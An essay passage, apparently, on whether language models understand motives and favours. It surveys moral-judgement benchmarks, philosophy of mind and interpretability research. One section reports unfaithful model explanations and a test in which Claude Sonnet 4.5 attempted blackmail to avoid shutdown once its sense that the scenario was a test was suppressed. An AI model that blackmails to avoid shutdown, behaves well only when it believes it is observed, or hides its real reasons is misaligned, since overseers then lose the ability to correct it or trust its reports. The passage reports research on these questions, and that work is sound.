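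The researchers combined steadiness under rewording with three other measures, one of which lowers a model's score if it acts in about half of the runs and holds back in the rest. That makes sense for an agent that people need to rely on, but it would be the wrong standard for generosity. If going back is optional, a decent repairer may go one Saturday and stay at home the next. His choices can vary without confusion, as long as he doesn't think the visit is a favour one week and a duty the next when nothing else has changed.

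Henselmans and colleagues also tested how well models defend their verdicts. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas, identified the type of argument each model used, and then asked the standard critical questions for that type. For instance, if a model argued that the repairer should go because the customer needed help, the questions might include whether mending the rail would help her. The models' defences scored well above the minimum on every measure, although the two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the models tested.

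Together, the two studies suggest that models can defend their verdicts well even when those verdicts depend on wording. A model might read one version of the story and make a good case that the repairer owed the visit, then read another and make a good case that the visit was pure kindness. A good defence would then be weak evidence that the reasons it gives produced the verdict. Henselmans and colleagues found a related problem within single answers. On at least a fifth of the dilemmas, every model whose reasoning they could examine gave a different type of argument in its answer than in its prior reasoning. People do this too, and a different argument can still be sound.

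Verdicts should still change when a morally relevant fact changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. In modified versions, they spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the suffering more vividly, or said that the people at risk were the model's own family. Nearly all the models favored breaking the rule more often in these versions, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

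The models shifted most, on average, when the story spelled out the benefits, while the 132 people in a smaller survey shifted most when the people at risk were close to them (12 points, compared with 8 for the benefits). People aren't necessarily right about this, but relationships often affect what we owe. A son might have a duty to mend his mother's stair rail even if an unrelated person who had promised nothing would not. A model that gave too little weight to the relationship could miss this difference.

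### Ranking wrongs does not show where duty ends

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked whether models' moral choices fit any ranking. If a model judges disloyalty worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disrespect, it should also judge disloyalty worse than disrespect, a property called transitivity. The researchers gave five models pairs of short descriptions, each showing a violation of one of seven moral principles, and asked which was morally worse. Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles twelve times, once for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders.

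Of the resulting 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking, meaning that for each pair the model followed the ranking with a probability of at least 50%. Only eight fitted when the threshold was 90%, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Wasson and colleagues conclude that most of the models lack the structure that a test of moral competence would need.

But 36 out of 60 is far better than chance. There are 2²¹ ways to answer the 21 questions, and only 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 5,040 of them fit a ranking, so random answers would fit one about once in 416 attempts. The stronger evidence against the models is that swapping the two descriptions in each pair changed the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of them, xAI's Grok almost completely reversed its ranking.

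The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and it is unclear whether reasoning would help. Sauter and Schirmer found that turning reasoning on made only a marginal difference in their dilemmas, but they were testing something else.

Even a perfect ranking of actions from worst to best would not show where duty ends and generosity begins. Most people would agree that mending the rail is better than warning the customer about it, and that warning her is better than doing nothing. They could still disagree about whether the repairer had to mend the rail or only had to warn her.

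### What questions about right and wrong leave out

None of these studies separately scores whether a model can tell if a good act was required. Wasson and colleagues ask only which of two violations is worse. In Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, the choice is between breaking a rule and keeping it. One of the points written for a particular MoReBench dilemma might be that an act is optional, but models get no separate score for noticing this.

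*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used examples of transgressions, half involving direct harm to a person and half breaking a social convention. The AI gave better answers than people did, by a wider margin for the harmful acts. Telling harm from a breach of convention is a moral skill, but the study did not test whether AI can tell duty from generosity, because all the acts were transgressions.

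In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing tests for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgements. If those judgements cover only who was in the wrong, a perfect match would not show whether a model can recognise generosity. Some studies, for example, take their correct answers from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", whose users decide whether someone in a dispute behaved badly. They would probably decide that neither the repairer who gives up his Saturday nor the one who spends it with a newspaper did anything wrong.

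A better test would have separate questions about whether going back was good and whether staying at home would have been wrong. The table gives the answers most people would probably accept.

| What happened | Good to go back? | Wrong to stay at home? | Wrong to go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He promised nothing and left the rail no worse | Yes | No | No |
| He promised to finish it on Saturday | Yes | Yes | No |
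| He took out the screws and told nobody | Yes | Yes | No |
| He promised nothing, and she has moved out of a house that is about to come down | No | No | No |

Asking whether he did wrong is not enough, because the correct answer in the last column is always "no". A model that gave that answer every time would score full marks even if it couldn't tell a favour from a kept promise. The other two columns can be used to test for that difference, and the final case can reveal whether a model praises any unpaid work.

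Asking whether the customer could fairly have complained if the man had stayed at home is clearer than asking how much praise he deserves or whether he "ought" to have gone back. The amount of praise someone deserves doesn't show whether they did more than their duty. A firefighter who enters a burning house deserves a lot of praise for doing her duty, while someone who holds a door open deserves little for doing more than his. People also use "ought" to give advice, so it doesn't always imply a duty.

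As in the stair-rail test of motives, testers should also ask the model to explain its answers and give it altered versions of each case. If its explanation is that he had to go back because he had taken out the screws, its answer should change in a version where he left the screws in place.

Some unusual answers would not be mistakes. Perfectionists, who think that the best available act is always a duty, would say that the repairer had to go back even in the first case, and a model might give the same answer for the same reasons. Researchers could allow for this by collecting answers from many people and checking whether a model's answers are consistent. If a model's answer changed from duty to favour when the question was reworded, perfectionism could not justify the change.

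## Whether functional competence amounts to understanding

Suppose a later model identifies the repairer's motive as reliably as people do, explains what was good about the visit, and gives the same verdict however the case is worded. It would then have functional competence with favours. Some philosophers would still say it doesn't understand why he went back, and their arguments don't depend on the model making mistakes.

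### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle gave the best-known of these arguments in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He was responding to programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story doesn't mention it, and Schank's programs could do the same. Some researchers concluded that such a program understood the story.

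Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese, and the rules tell him which characters to send back, identifying each character only by its shape. With good enough rules, nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger. He would be doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so if following the rules doesn't make him understand the story, running the program doesn't make the computer understand it either. The people outside could also ask why the repairer went back. Searle would send out the characters for "because she might have fallen" without knowing that the story was about stairs.

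He later reduced the argument to three premises:

1. A computer program works on symbols purely by their form.
2. A mind has contents, which means that its thoughts are about things.
3. Working on symbols by their form is not enough to give them content.

If all three are true, running a program is not enough to give a machine a mind. Most of the dispute is over the third, which Searle uses the room to support. Paul and Patricia Churchland answered in 1990 with a similar thought experiment, in which a man in a dark room waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. He is wrong, because he is waving the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light. A man with a rulebook may be a similarly poor guide to what a program can do. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token,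 which would take a man doing one operation a second over 6,000 years. Searle could reply that speed makes no difference to what symbols mean, but few people have clear intuitions about a process like that.

The systems reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the paper. The whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a brain can understand English although no single neuron does.

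Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that he would now have two barely connected sets of abilities, one for English and one for Chinese. He could produce a sensible answer in Chinese about why the repairer went back, yet have no idea when asked in English. When he says that he doesn't understand Chinese, he is reporting only on the first set. Searle thought it absurd to credit the second with understanding, since it only matches shapes. But the two sides disagree about whether matching shapes could ever amount to understanding, so neither can use its answer as a premise.

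Searle thought that brains are machines, and that they understand because of their biological powers, not because they run the right program. His argument therefore supports a narrower claim than "a machine cannot understand why he went back", though it would apply to every language model.

### Block's lookup table

Ned Block gave a different argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers writing out every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour and storing them all in a machine. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and sends the next line. It would pass any one-hour test, including one about stair rails. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

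Nobody could build Block's machine. With ten sensible choices for each word, a hundred-word conversation could go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument only requires that the machine be possible in principle. If two systems could give identical answers when only one of them was intelligent, we can't tell from the answers alone which one is intelligent. We also need to know how each system produces them.

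Searle thought that no program could produce understanding by itself, so looking inside a language model could never change his mind. Block, however, objected to one kind of internal organisation, and researchers can investigate whether a given model is organised that way.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a sceptical view that language models are real-world approximations of Block's machine. The comparison can't be exact, because even a very large model fits on a few hard drives. It cannot store all its replies, as Block's machine does, so it must work most of them out. It might do so shallowly, for example by relying on which words tend to follow which. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models do some of this and also memorise parts of their training text, but they deny that models do nothing else.

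### Bender and Koller's octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between form and what a speaker is trying to communicate. What speakers try to communicate is usually about something outside language, such as a stair rail. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn the other side of this relation.

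They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts off one of the people and answers in their place. It manages small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

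Language models have "read" so much about bears that they can usually suggest something, so we should no longer expect them to fail this example in practice. Bender (2026) does not think this helps, writing in *Artificial Intelligence* that chatbots are still "only manipulating linguistic form". She compares them with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, which turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum was shocked when people confided in ELIZA even though they knew it was a program. Bender's explanation is that we make sense of any text by asking what its author must have meant, so we imagine a mind behind it even when there isn't one.

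That is a good reason not to trust the impression that a chatbot understands. It can't show that the impression is false, because a chatbot that did understand would give us the same impression.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that this criticism assumes words get their meaning from speakers' intentions and from things in the world. On rival theories, a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words or on the inferences it supports. Knowing what "favour" means would then largely consist of knowing that a favour is not owed, that it usually benefits someone, and that the right response is thanks. A model could learn much of that from text. The same paper questions whether the inferential theory fits language models, partly because the theory also relies on representations of the world that exist before language, which models don't have.

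An experiment by Li and colleagues, which that paper describes, is some evidence against the claim that a system can't learn about the world from form. They trained a small model only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, which it had never been shown, and when the researchers altered that representation, its behaviour changed to match. Othello is a favourable case, because the moves determine the position of every piece, whereas no sequence of words determines the state of a staircase so completely. Still, the octopus might have worked out more about the islands than Bender and Koller allow.

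### Predicting a system by its beliefs

Daniel Dennett thought that the question of what is "really" inside a system often rests on a mistake. We predict a chess program's next move by supposing that it wants to protect its queen and believes that a bishop is under threat, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* presents this stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about the system's real nature. But in *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argued that if we can reliably predict a system in a wide range of situations by attributing beliefs and desires to it, then it has them, because being predictable in this way is all there is to having them.

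This doesn't make everything a believer. Saying that the repairer believes the rail is loose helps us predict what the repairer will do, but saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't help us predict anything, because we already knew it would stay there.

Dennett's view sets a higher standard for models than it first appears to. If a model calls the visit a favour when asked one way and a duty when asked another, as some models' verdicts on other dilemmas suggest it might, we can't predict its answers well by attributing either belief to it. But if a model got motives and favours right in all the altered stories, then on Dennett's view it would believe that the customer might have fallen, and there would be no further fact for Searle to deny.

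Block's table is the obvious counterexample, since we could predict it in the same way. Dennett's defenders can reply that no such table could exist, so the systems we actually meet can be that predictable only if they are suitably organised inside. That seems true of anything we could build, but Dennett's defenders then concede much of Block's point, because their explanation now relies partly on internal organisation.

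In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of representation, and they reject the argument that a system without senses can't represent anything. They find the evidence on dispositions to act inconclusive. The conclusion about representation matters more for the repairer, because a model has to represent his situation to explain why he went back, but it doesn't obviously need to want anything itself.

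In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the bolder view that models such as ChatGPT fully understand, believe, want and intend. They start from ordinary descriptions of what these systems do, such as that ChatGPT answers questions. They argue that whoever answers a question normally knows something, and whoever knows something believes it. They think it is a fallacy to object that the system is "just" predicting words, since a low-level description of a brain would make people seem equally unlikely to understand anything.

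Cappelen and Dever are right that "it only predicts words" doesn't settle whether ChatGPT understands. But their argument depends mostly on its first step, that ChatGPT gives explanations. We also say that a cash machine answers our question about our balance, and the man in the Chinese room hands out answers too. A sceptic can accept that ChatGPT produces an explanation of why the repairer went back and still ask whether it *gives* one in the sense that implies understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes Cappelen and Dever's observation that the sense of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with current models. The paper objects that better performance could simply make Weizenbaum's illusion stronger.

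### Playing a part

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds offer another way to describe chatbots in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A model has learned to continue text in the voices of many different people, and a chatbot is the model playing one part, usually a helpful assistant. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. Unlike a person, it may not have picked one, and if we rerun its last turn, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

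If a chatbot says it found the repairer's kindness touching, then on Shanahan and colleagues' account it is saying what such a character would say, and we shouldn't treat the remark as a report of anything the model felt.

The account gives much less reason to doubt what a chatbot says about other people. An actor can play a brilliant doctor without knowing any medicine because a writer supplies the diagnoses, but nobody writes the model's lines. To play a perceptive neighbour who explains one unfamiliar favour after another, the model has to come up with explanations that really are perceptive. Whether it is "really" the neighbour makes little difference to whether it can work out why a man went back to mend a rail.

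### Several kinds of understanding

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggest in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023) that researchers may be arguing over a word that covers several abilities. They cite a 2022 survey in which 51% of 480 language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. People understand largely through concepts and causal models that compress a modest amount of experience, while language models draw on correlations across far more text than anyone could read. Mitchell and Krakauer propose studying these as different modes of understanding and finding out where each works and fails. Searle would say that what language models do isn't understanding at all, so the proposal won't end the argument, though it does encourage more specific questions.

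Beckmann and Queloz ask such questions about what goes on inside a model. They assume that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and distinguish three kinds of understanding by the connections a model has formed.

| Kind | What the model has formed | What it might be for a favour |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal feature for something that appears under many descriptions | Recognising unpaid help whether the story says "no charge" or "he waved away her purse" |
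| State of the world | Connections between features that record particular facts | This man promised nothing, and this customer still uses the stairs |
| Principled | A compact mechanism that covers many facts at once | If he already owed her the visit, it was not a favour |

The third kind is what separates a student who can adapt a proof from one who has memorised it. Small models sometimes shift from memorising to generalising during training, which researchers call grokking. For a long time the model does well only on its training examples. Then it fairly suddenly starts to solve new ones, and its internal complexity usually falls. It seems to have replaced many memorised cases with something like a rule. A lookup table could not do this, because adding cases only makes it longer.

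Beckmann and Queloz stress that the same model may use a compact rule for one task and a crude shortcut for another. Researchers who find that a model uses a rule for arithmetic therefore can't infer anything about how it handles favours, and have to look at the mechanism for each task.

Work by Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet illustrates what it takes for something inside a model to count as a representation. They found a feature that was active when text in various languages, or an image, concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, and that was strongest only for that bridge. To test whether this was more than a correlation, they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum. Claude then answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature evidently affected what the model said about the bridge, so it was not a passive by-product. The most informative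 studies of beliefs and emotions in models use the same method, changing a representation to see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Other people's beliefs

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang gave two small models short stories in which a character did or didn't notice a change. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from the models' internal activity whether something was true from the character's point of view and whether it was true from an all-knowing one. The probe could tell the two points of view apart. When the researchers pushed the activity in the directions the probe had found, the models became noticeably better or worse at questions about what the characters believed.

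Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced the process in more detail in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). They gave a Llama 3 model stories in which two characters each change what is in a container, and may or may not see what the other does. The model linked each character to a container and its contents, and used these links to answer questions about what a character believed. If the story said that one character could see the other, the model also represented that fact and used it to update its representation of what the first character believed. The researchers could change the model's answers by transferring these internal states from one story to another.

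These results count against the idea that models answer belief questions just by matching a familiar story, because a lookup table has no state that stands for who can see whom. They are weaker evidence about everyday competence, because the stories followed a few fixed patterns and the beliefs were about the contents of containers, not about why anyone acted. A model might also represent a belief correctly and fail to use it later. This seemed to happen when models identified that a shopper was unaware of the mouldy chips but still predicted that she would report them. Nobody seems to have looked inside a model to check whether this failure explains the error.

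### Emotion concepts

To explain the repairer's return, a model may also need to represent affection, worry or guilt. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model used the same representation of an emotion whether it belonged to the user, a character or the chatbot's own persona. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that emotion representations are consistent across languages and datasets, and that adjusting them could steer a model's text towards a chosen emotion even in Hindi, where the method worked least well.

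In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers pushed a model's internal states along a line from anger to joy. Three raters who didn't know the direction of the push all agreed that the tone had shifted as intended. The text stayed fluent when pushed toward joy but became garbled swearing when pushed toward anger, so the push toward anger changed more than the emotion.

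These experiments show that the representations influence what models write, but not that a model has emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains that human writing contains connections between fear, anger, joy and shame, and that a model could absorb these while learning to predict text. Changing the representation would then change the text simply because the model uses it for prediction. The paper suggests that evidence of the model's own emotions would have to track what had happened to the model, in a way that human emotion concepts in the training text couldn't fully explain.

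A representation of worry that applies to anybody may be preferable for explaining someone else's motive. A model that used one direction for its own persona's worry and an unrelated one for the repairer's would be less able to apply what it had learned about worry in general. But a model that has a concept of worry may still attribute worry to the wrong person or for the wrong reason.

### The J-space

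In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a method for finding out which words a model is ready to use, even if it never writes them. They call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the list of numbers at some point inside the model. J estimates how a small change in h affects the model's final state, now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand passages. The norm step adjusts the scale of that final state, W turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, giving a ranked list of words. Because J is an average, the list reflects what a state generally disposes the model to talk about, which may not be what it is about to write.

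The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens revealed "spider" inside the model, a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar replacements on 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, and the model gave the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time.

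Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the set of states made up of a few of these word representations. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity, but the model depends on it heavily for some tasks. When the researchers suppressed it, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on reasoning that needed an intermediate step fell almost to zero. A single representation could serve many purposes. For example, replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" could change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. However, only 76 of 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers gave the expected answer.

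Two of the experiments are closer to the repairer's case. In one, nine users each mentioned a recent bereavement while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. Words such as "grief" and "sympathy" were prominent in the J-space while the model was still reading the message. They were less prominent at that stage in a version of the model that had not been trained to be an assistant.

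In the other experiment, the researchers asked several Claude models to describe what someone was experiencing at a particular moment, such as while waiting by the phone for dreaded news. When they suppressed part of the J-space, the descriptions were still detailed and about that person, but read more like logs of events. The models' stories got only slightly worse overall, so the change was not just a general loss of writing ability. The same suppression also flattened the models' descriptions of their own supposed experiences. The J-space therefore seems to help models describe what a moment is like for someone, whether that is a person or the model itself.

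This is some of the best evidence so far against treating language models as lookup tables. A model that replied from a table would have no representation of "spider" that researchers could swap for "ant" to change its answer from eight legs to six. But the J-lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. It also shows which concepts are active but not how the model relates them, and a model has to relate them correctly to explain someone's motive. If the lens found "worry", "customer" and "fall" as a model read about the repairer, we still wouldn't know whether the model had represented the repairer as worried that the customer might fall, or the customer as worried that the repairer might.

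The name "workspace" comes from a theory of how information becomes available for people to report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether their models have experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was in progress, and that it changed partly in response to their questions. The work has therefore had some outside scrutiny, although Anthropic was studying its own models.

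### When a model explains its own answer

Models often justify an answer with a reason that played no part in how they reached it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two early models a series of examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic later slipped hints into questions for models that write out their reasoning. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

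Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers with the process inside the model. When it added 36 and 59, one part of the model estimated the size of the total while another worked out that it ended in 5. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. It had learned to add separately from learning how people explain addition.

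Gurnee and colleagues found a similar separation. They gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French when asked, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The swap changed the representation the model used to report the language without affecting the information it used to write in it.

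The researchers also forced a model to begin its answer by choosing the option it had previously rejected, on questions where neither option was plainly right. The word "BUT" became prominent in the J-space, yet the model still argued for the option in 88% of cases. Someone reading only the argument would see no sign of the conflict.

However, the reason a model states does sometimes affect what it does. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, it often wrote that the situation was clearly a test, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed representations of concepts such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test far less often and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The reason it had stated, that the situation was a test, was therefore part of why it had not attempted blackmail before. In most of the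 other runs, it still refused and gave ethical reasons.

What a model would say about its conduct can also affect that conduct. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give honest, principled reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them, but didn't train it on how to carry out the tasks. On one test, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 even though nobody interrupted it, then rose to 0.22 when the researchers suppressed the ethical concepts that the training had added. So the words a model would use to explain itself are sometimes connected to the concepts it reasons with, although the two were separate for addition.

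A model's explanation of the repairer could still be right. People also misreport how they reach their judgements of each other, and we still think they can understand other people. But the risk of misreporting gives researchers another reason to change the facts of a story instead of relying on a model's own justification. Changing the model's representation of those facts would be even better.

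### Which of these arguments are about motives?

If Searle's Chinese room argument is right, a program can't by itself understand why the repairer went back, but it can't understand why water boils either. The argument therefore doesn't support Smith and Chida's view that there is something special about understanding people.

Block's worry also applies to every subject, but the answer may vary by subject. A model could have a compact mechanism for arithmetic and little more than stock phrases for favours. Researchers could investigate this with the methods they used for the spider. They would give a model the story in which the repairer promised nothing, find its representation of that fact, and replace it with the one from a story in which he had promised to return. If the model then said that he owed her the visit, and still answered questions about the stairs correctly, it would be using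 the promise to tell a duty from a favour. If it went on praising his generosity, its verdict would probably not depend on that representation. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on motives or favours.

Bender and Koller's argument is about language in general. Like Smith's point about tacit knowledge, it may be weaker for motives than for stair rails, since nobody can see or touch someone else's motive. But a human reader has had motives of her own. She has put off a job, worried about someone, and gone back. A critic can argue that she draws on this experience to understand the repairer, and that text cannot replace it. Unlike the Chinese room argument, this one would not depend on a machine's chemistry.

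## Whether understanding an act of care requires feeling

Some philosophers believe that we can understand another person's reasons only through re-enactment, which means drawing on ourselves to think the reasons through as if they were our own. A woman who hears why the repairer went back, for example, may think of a Saturday she once gave up for someone else. If these philosophers are right, understanding a motive differs in kind from understanding why water boils, and a machine might be capable of only the second.

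### Thinking through someone else's reasons

In *The Idea of History* (1946), R. G. Collingwood, a philosopher and archaeologist of Roman Britain, imagined a historian reading an edict by a Roman emperor. The historian could translate every word and still not know why the emperor issued it. To find out, he has to picture the situation as the emperor saw it, consider the alternatives, and work out why this edict might have seemed the best of them. A physicist can explain why water boils without reconstructing anyone's reasoning.

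Jane Heal, and later Karsten Stueber in *Rediscovering Empathy* (2006), argued along these lines that a theory of how people behave could never be enough to understand their reasons. Suppose a theory correctly predicted that a man like the repairer returns to a job like this one 60% of the time. We would know what to expect but not what he saw in going back, so he would be as puzzling as Quinn's man who turns on radios.

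Heal adds that no theory could list in advance every fact that might matter to a decision. The danger on the stairs favours going back unless the customer has moved out or asked the repairer to stay away, or his own child is ill, and there are endless other exceptions. People deal with this by thinking about the situation itself, using the same ability they use to make their own decisions. Heal calls this co-cognition. For example, you can work out what total a friend will reach when she adds up a bill by adding it up yourself, without any theory of how brains do arithmetic.

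Stueber's argument depends on the difference between observing a decision and making one. An observer may know that the repairer believed the rail was loose, and that such beliefs tend to lead to such visits. But the repairer was asking himself what to do, and the loose rail was his reason because it counted in favour of visiting. Stueber thinks the observer can see it as a reason only by asking the same question in imagination and finding that the rail would count for her too. If he is right, a being that never deliberates cannot understand anyone's reasons, however well it predicts what they do.

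The observer can understand the repair without feeling what the repairer felt. Collingwood held that we can re-enact thoughts but not sensations, so a historian can follow Epicurus's arguments without knowing how the flowers in his garden smelled. The observer has to understand why the loose rail led the repairer to visit on Saturday, and she might do that calmly.

### Motives people have never had

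One objection to the view that understanding requires feeling is that people understand motives they have never had. Someone who has never drunk alcohol can understand why a drinker hides bottles, and historians can explain religious persecution without having wanted to burn a heretic.

Defenders of re-enactment answer that the observer need only suppose the other person's beliefs and aims and reason from them. She can suppose that honour matters more than life and see why a man who thought so would fight a duel. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the view less useful as an argument against machine understanding, since the observer no longer needs to have had the motive herself. She may even have learned about honour entirely from books. Stueber accepts that people need information of this kind to understand someone very unlike themselves.

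A different objection comes from the mistakes people make in predicting each other. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported an experiment with one-dollar lottery tickets. People who had chosen their own ticket asked for $8.67 on average to sell it, while people who had been handed one asked for $1.96. Most of us find this surprising. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols pointed out that if we predicted other people by running our own decision-making, we should get this right, because ours presumably has the same quirk. A mistaken theory of behaviour would explain our surprise better.

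Heal replied that re-enactment applies only where one thought gives a reason for the next, and choosing a ticket gives nobody a reason to value it more. That protects her view but leaves out much of what may have made the repairer go back, such as habit or an urge to finish the job. We can't find out how strong that urge was by thinking through his reasons. Re-enactment is more convincing as an account of how we see that the danger to the customer was a reason to go back than as a way to find out which of several influences moved him.

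### When a language model continues the reasoning

Suppose a language model receives the words "The rail is loose, she is unsteady on her feet, and I'm free on Saturday, so". It will probably continue with a plan to go back. It may have re-enacted the repairer's reasoning, or only recorded the form such reasoning usually takes in print.

On Heal's version of the view, there is a fair case that the model re-enacts. Nobody gave it a theory of repairers, and it seems to handle the repairer's problem with the same ability it would use if a user asked what to do about a loose rail, much as Heal says people do. At least one model also uses the same internal representation of an emotion for itself and for others. The failure with the mouldy chips fits too, since people who put themselves in someone else's place often forget to set aside what they alone know, and the models that expected Mary to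 report the mould may have done the same. But a model that had only learned that stories about mouldy food end in complaints would also make that mistake.

Researchers could look for a shared mechanism directly. They could find the internal representation of danger that a model uses when it advises someone about a loose rail, weaken that representation, and then ask the model why the repairer went back. If the advice and the explanation changed together, the model would be using one ability for both, as co-cognition requires. If only the advice changed, the explanation probably came from another source, such as stock phrases about kind tradesmen.

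Such an experiment would not satisfy Stueber, because he also requires the danger to count as a reason for whoever does the imagining. A critic can object that a model only registers that people who write such sentences tend to write next about going back. Currie (2026) argues that GPT has no substantive point of view. If so, it has no point of view of its own from which to take up the repairer's.

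A defender of the model can point out that a human observer doesn't treat the danger as a reason to act either. She imagines deciding to mend the rail and then carries on with her day. The difference between her and the model must lie in what she would do if the loose rail were in front of her, which depends on whether she has anything at stake. Unfamiliar cases are the best evidence on the narrower question of whether the model can follow the repairer's reasoning. If it adjusts sensibly when the repairer is afraid of the customer's dog, or when his help would humiliate her proud son, it has handled some of the exceptions that Heal thought no theory could list.

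### Knowing a feeling and sharing it

Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, while affective empathy is feeling something of what they feel. The repairer shows cognitive empathy if he sees that the customer is frightened of the stairs, and affective empathy if his own stomach tightens as he watches her climb them. Either can occur alone. A nurse can recognise pain without wincing, and a newborn may cry when other babies cry without knowing anything about them.

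Many psychologists add concern for the other person's welfare as a third kind of empathy. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* predicts that AI will do quite well at recognising emotions but argues that current systems neither share them nor care about the person feeling them. *In praise of empathic AI* similarly reports that ChatGPT took people's perspectives and expressed sorrow for them, but also said that it cannot share feelings as humans do.

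Researchers disagree about which of these should be called empathy. The psychologist Mark Davis, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, complains that "everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees", and would rather have researchers name the specific process they mean. The choice of definition can settle in advance whether AI counts as empathic. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* observes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so the claim that "AI cannot be empathic because it cannot feel" applies a stricter standard than doctors normally have to meet. Working out the repairer's motive is a cognitive task, so the useful question in his case is whether cognitive empathy requires affective empathy.

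### Resonance in the consulting room

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". In medicine, they take empathy to be an effort, guided by emotion, to imagine what a particular moment is like for a particular patient. A patient who says anxiously that her headache kept coming back may tell the doctor more only when she senses that the doctor has grasped how much this matters. The paper cites studies in which patients with empathic doctors reveal more, are more likely to follow their treatment, and cope better with bad news.

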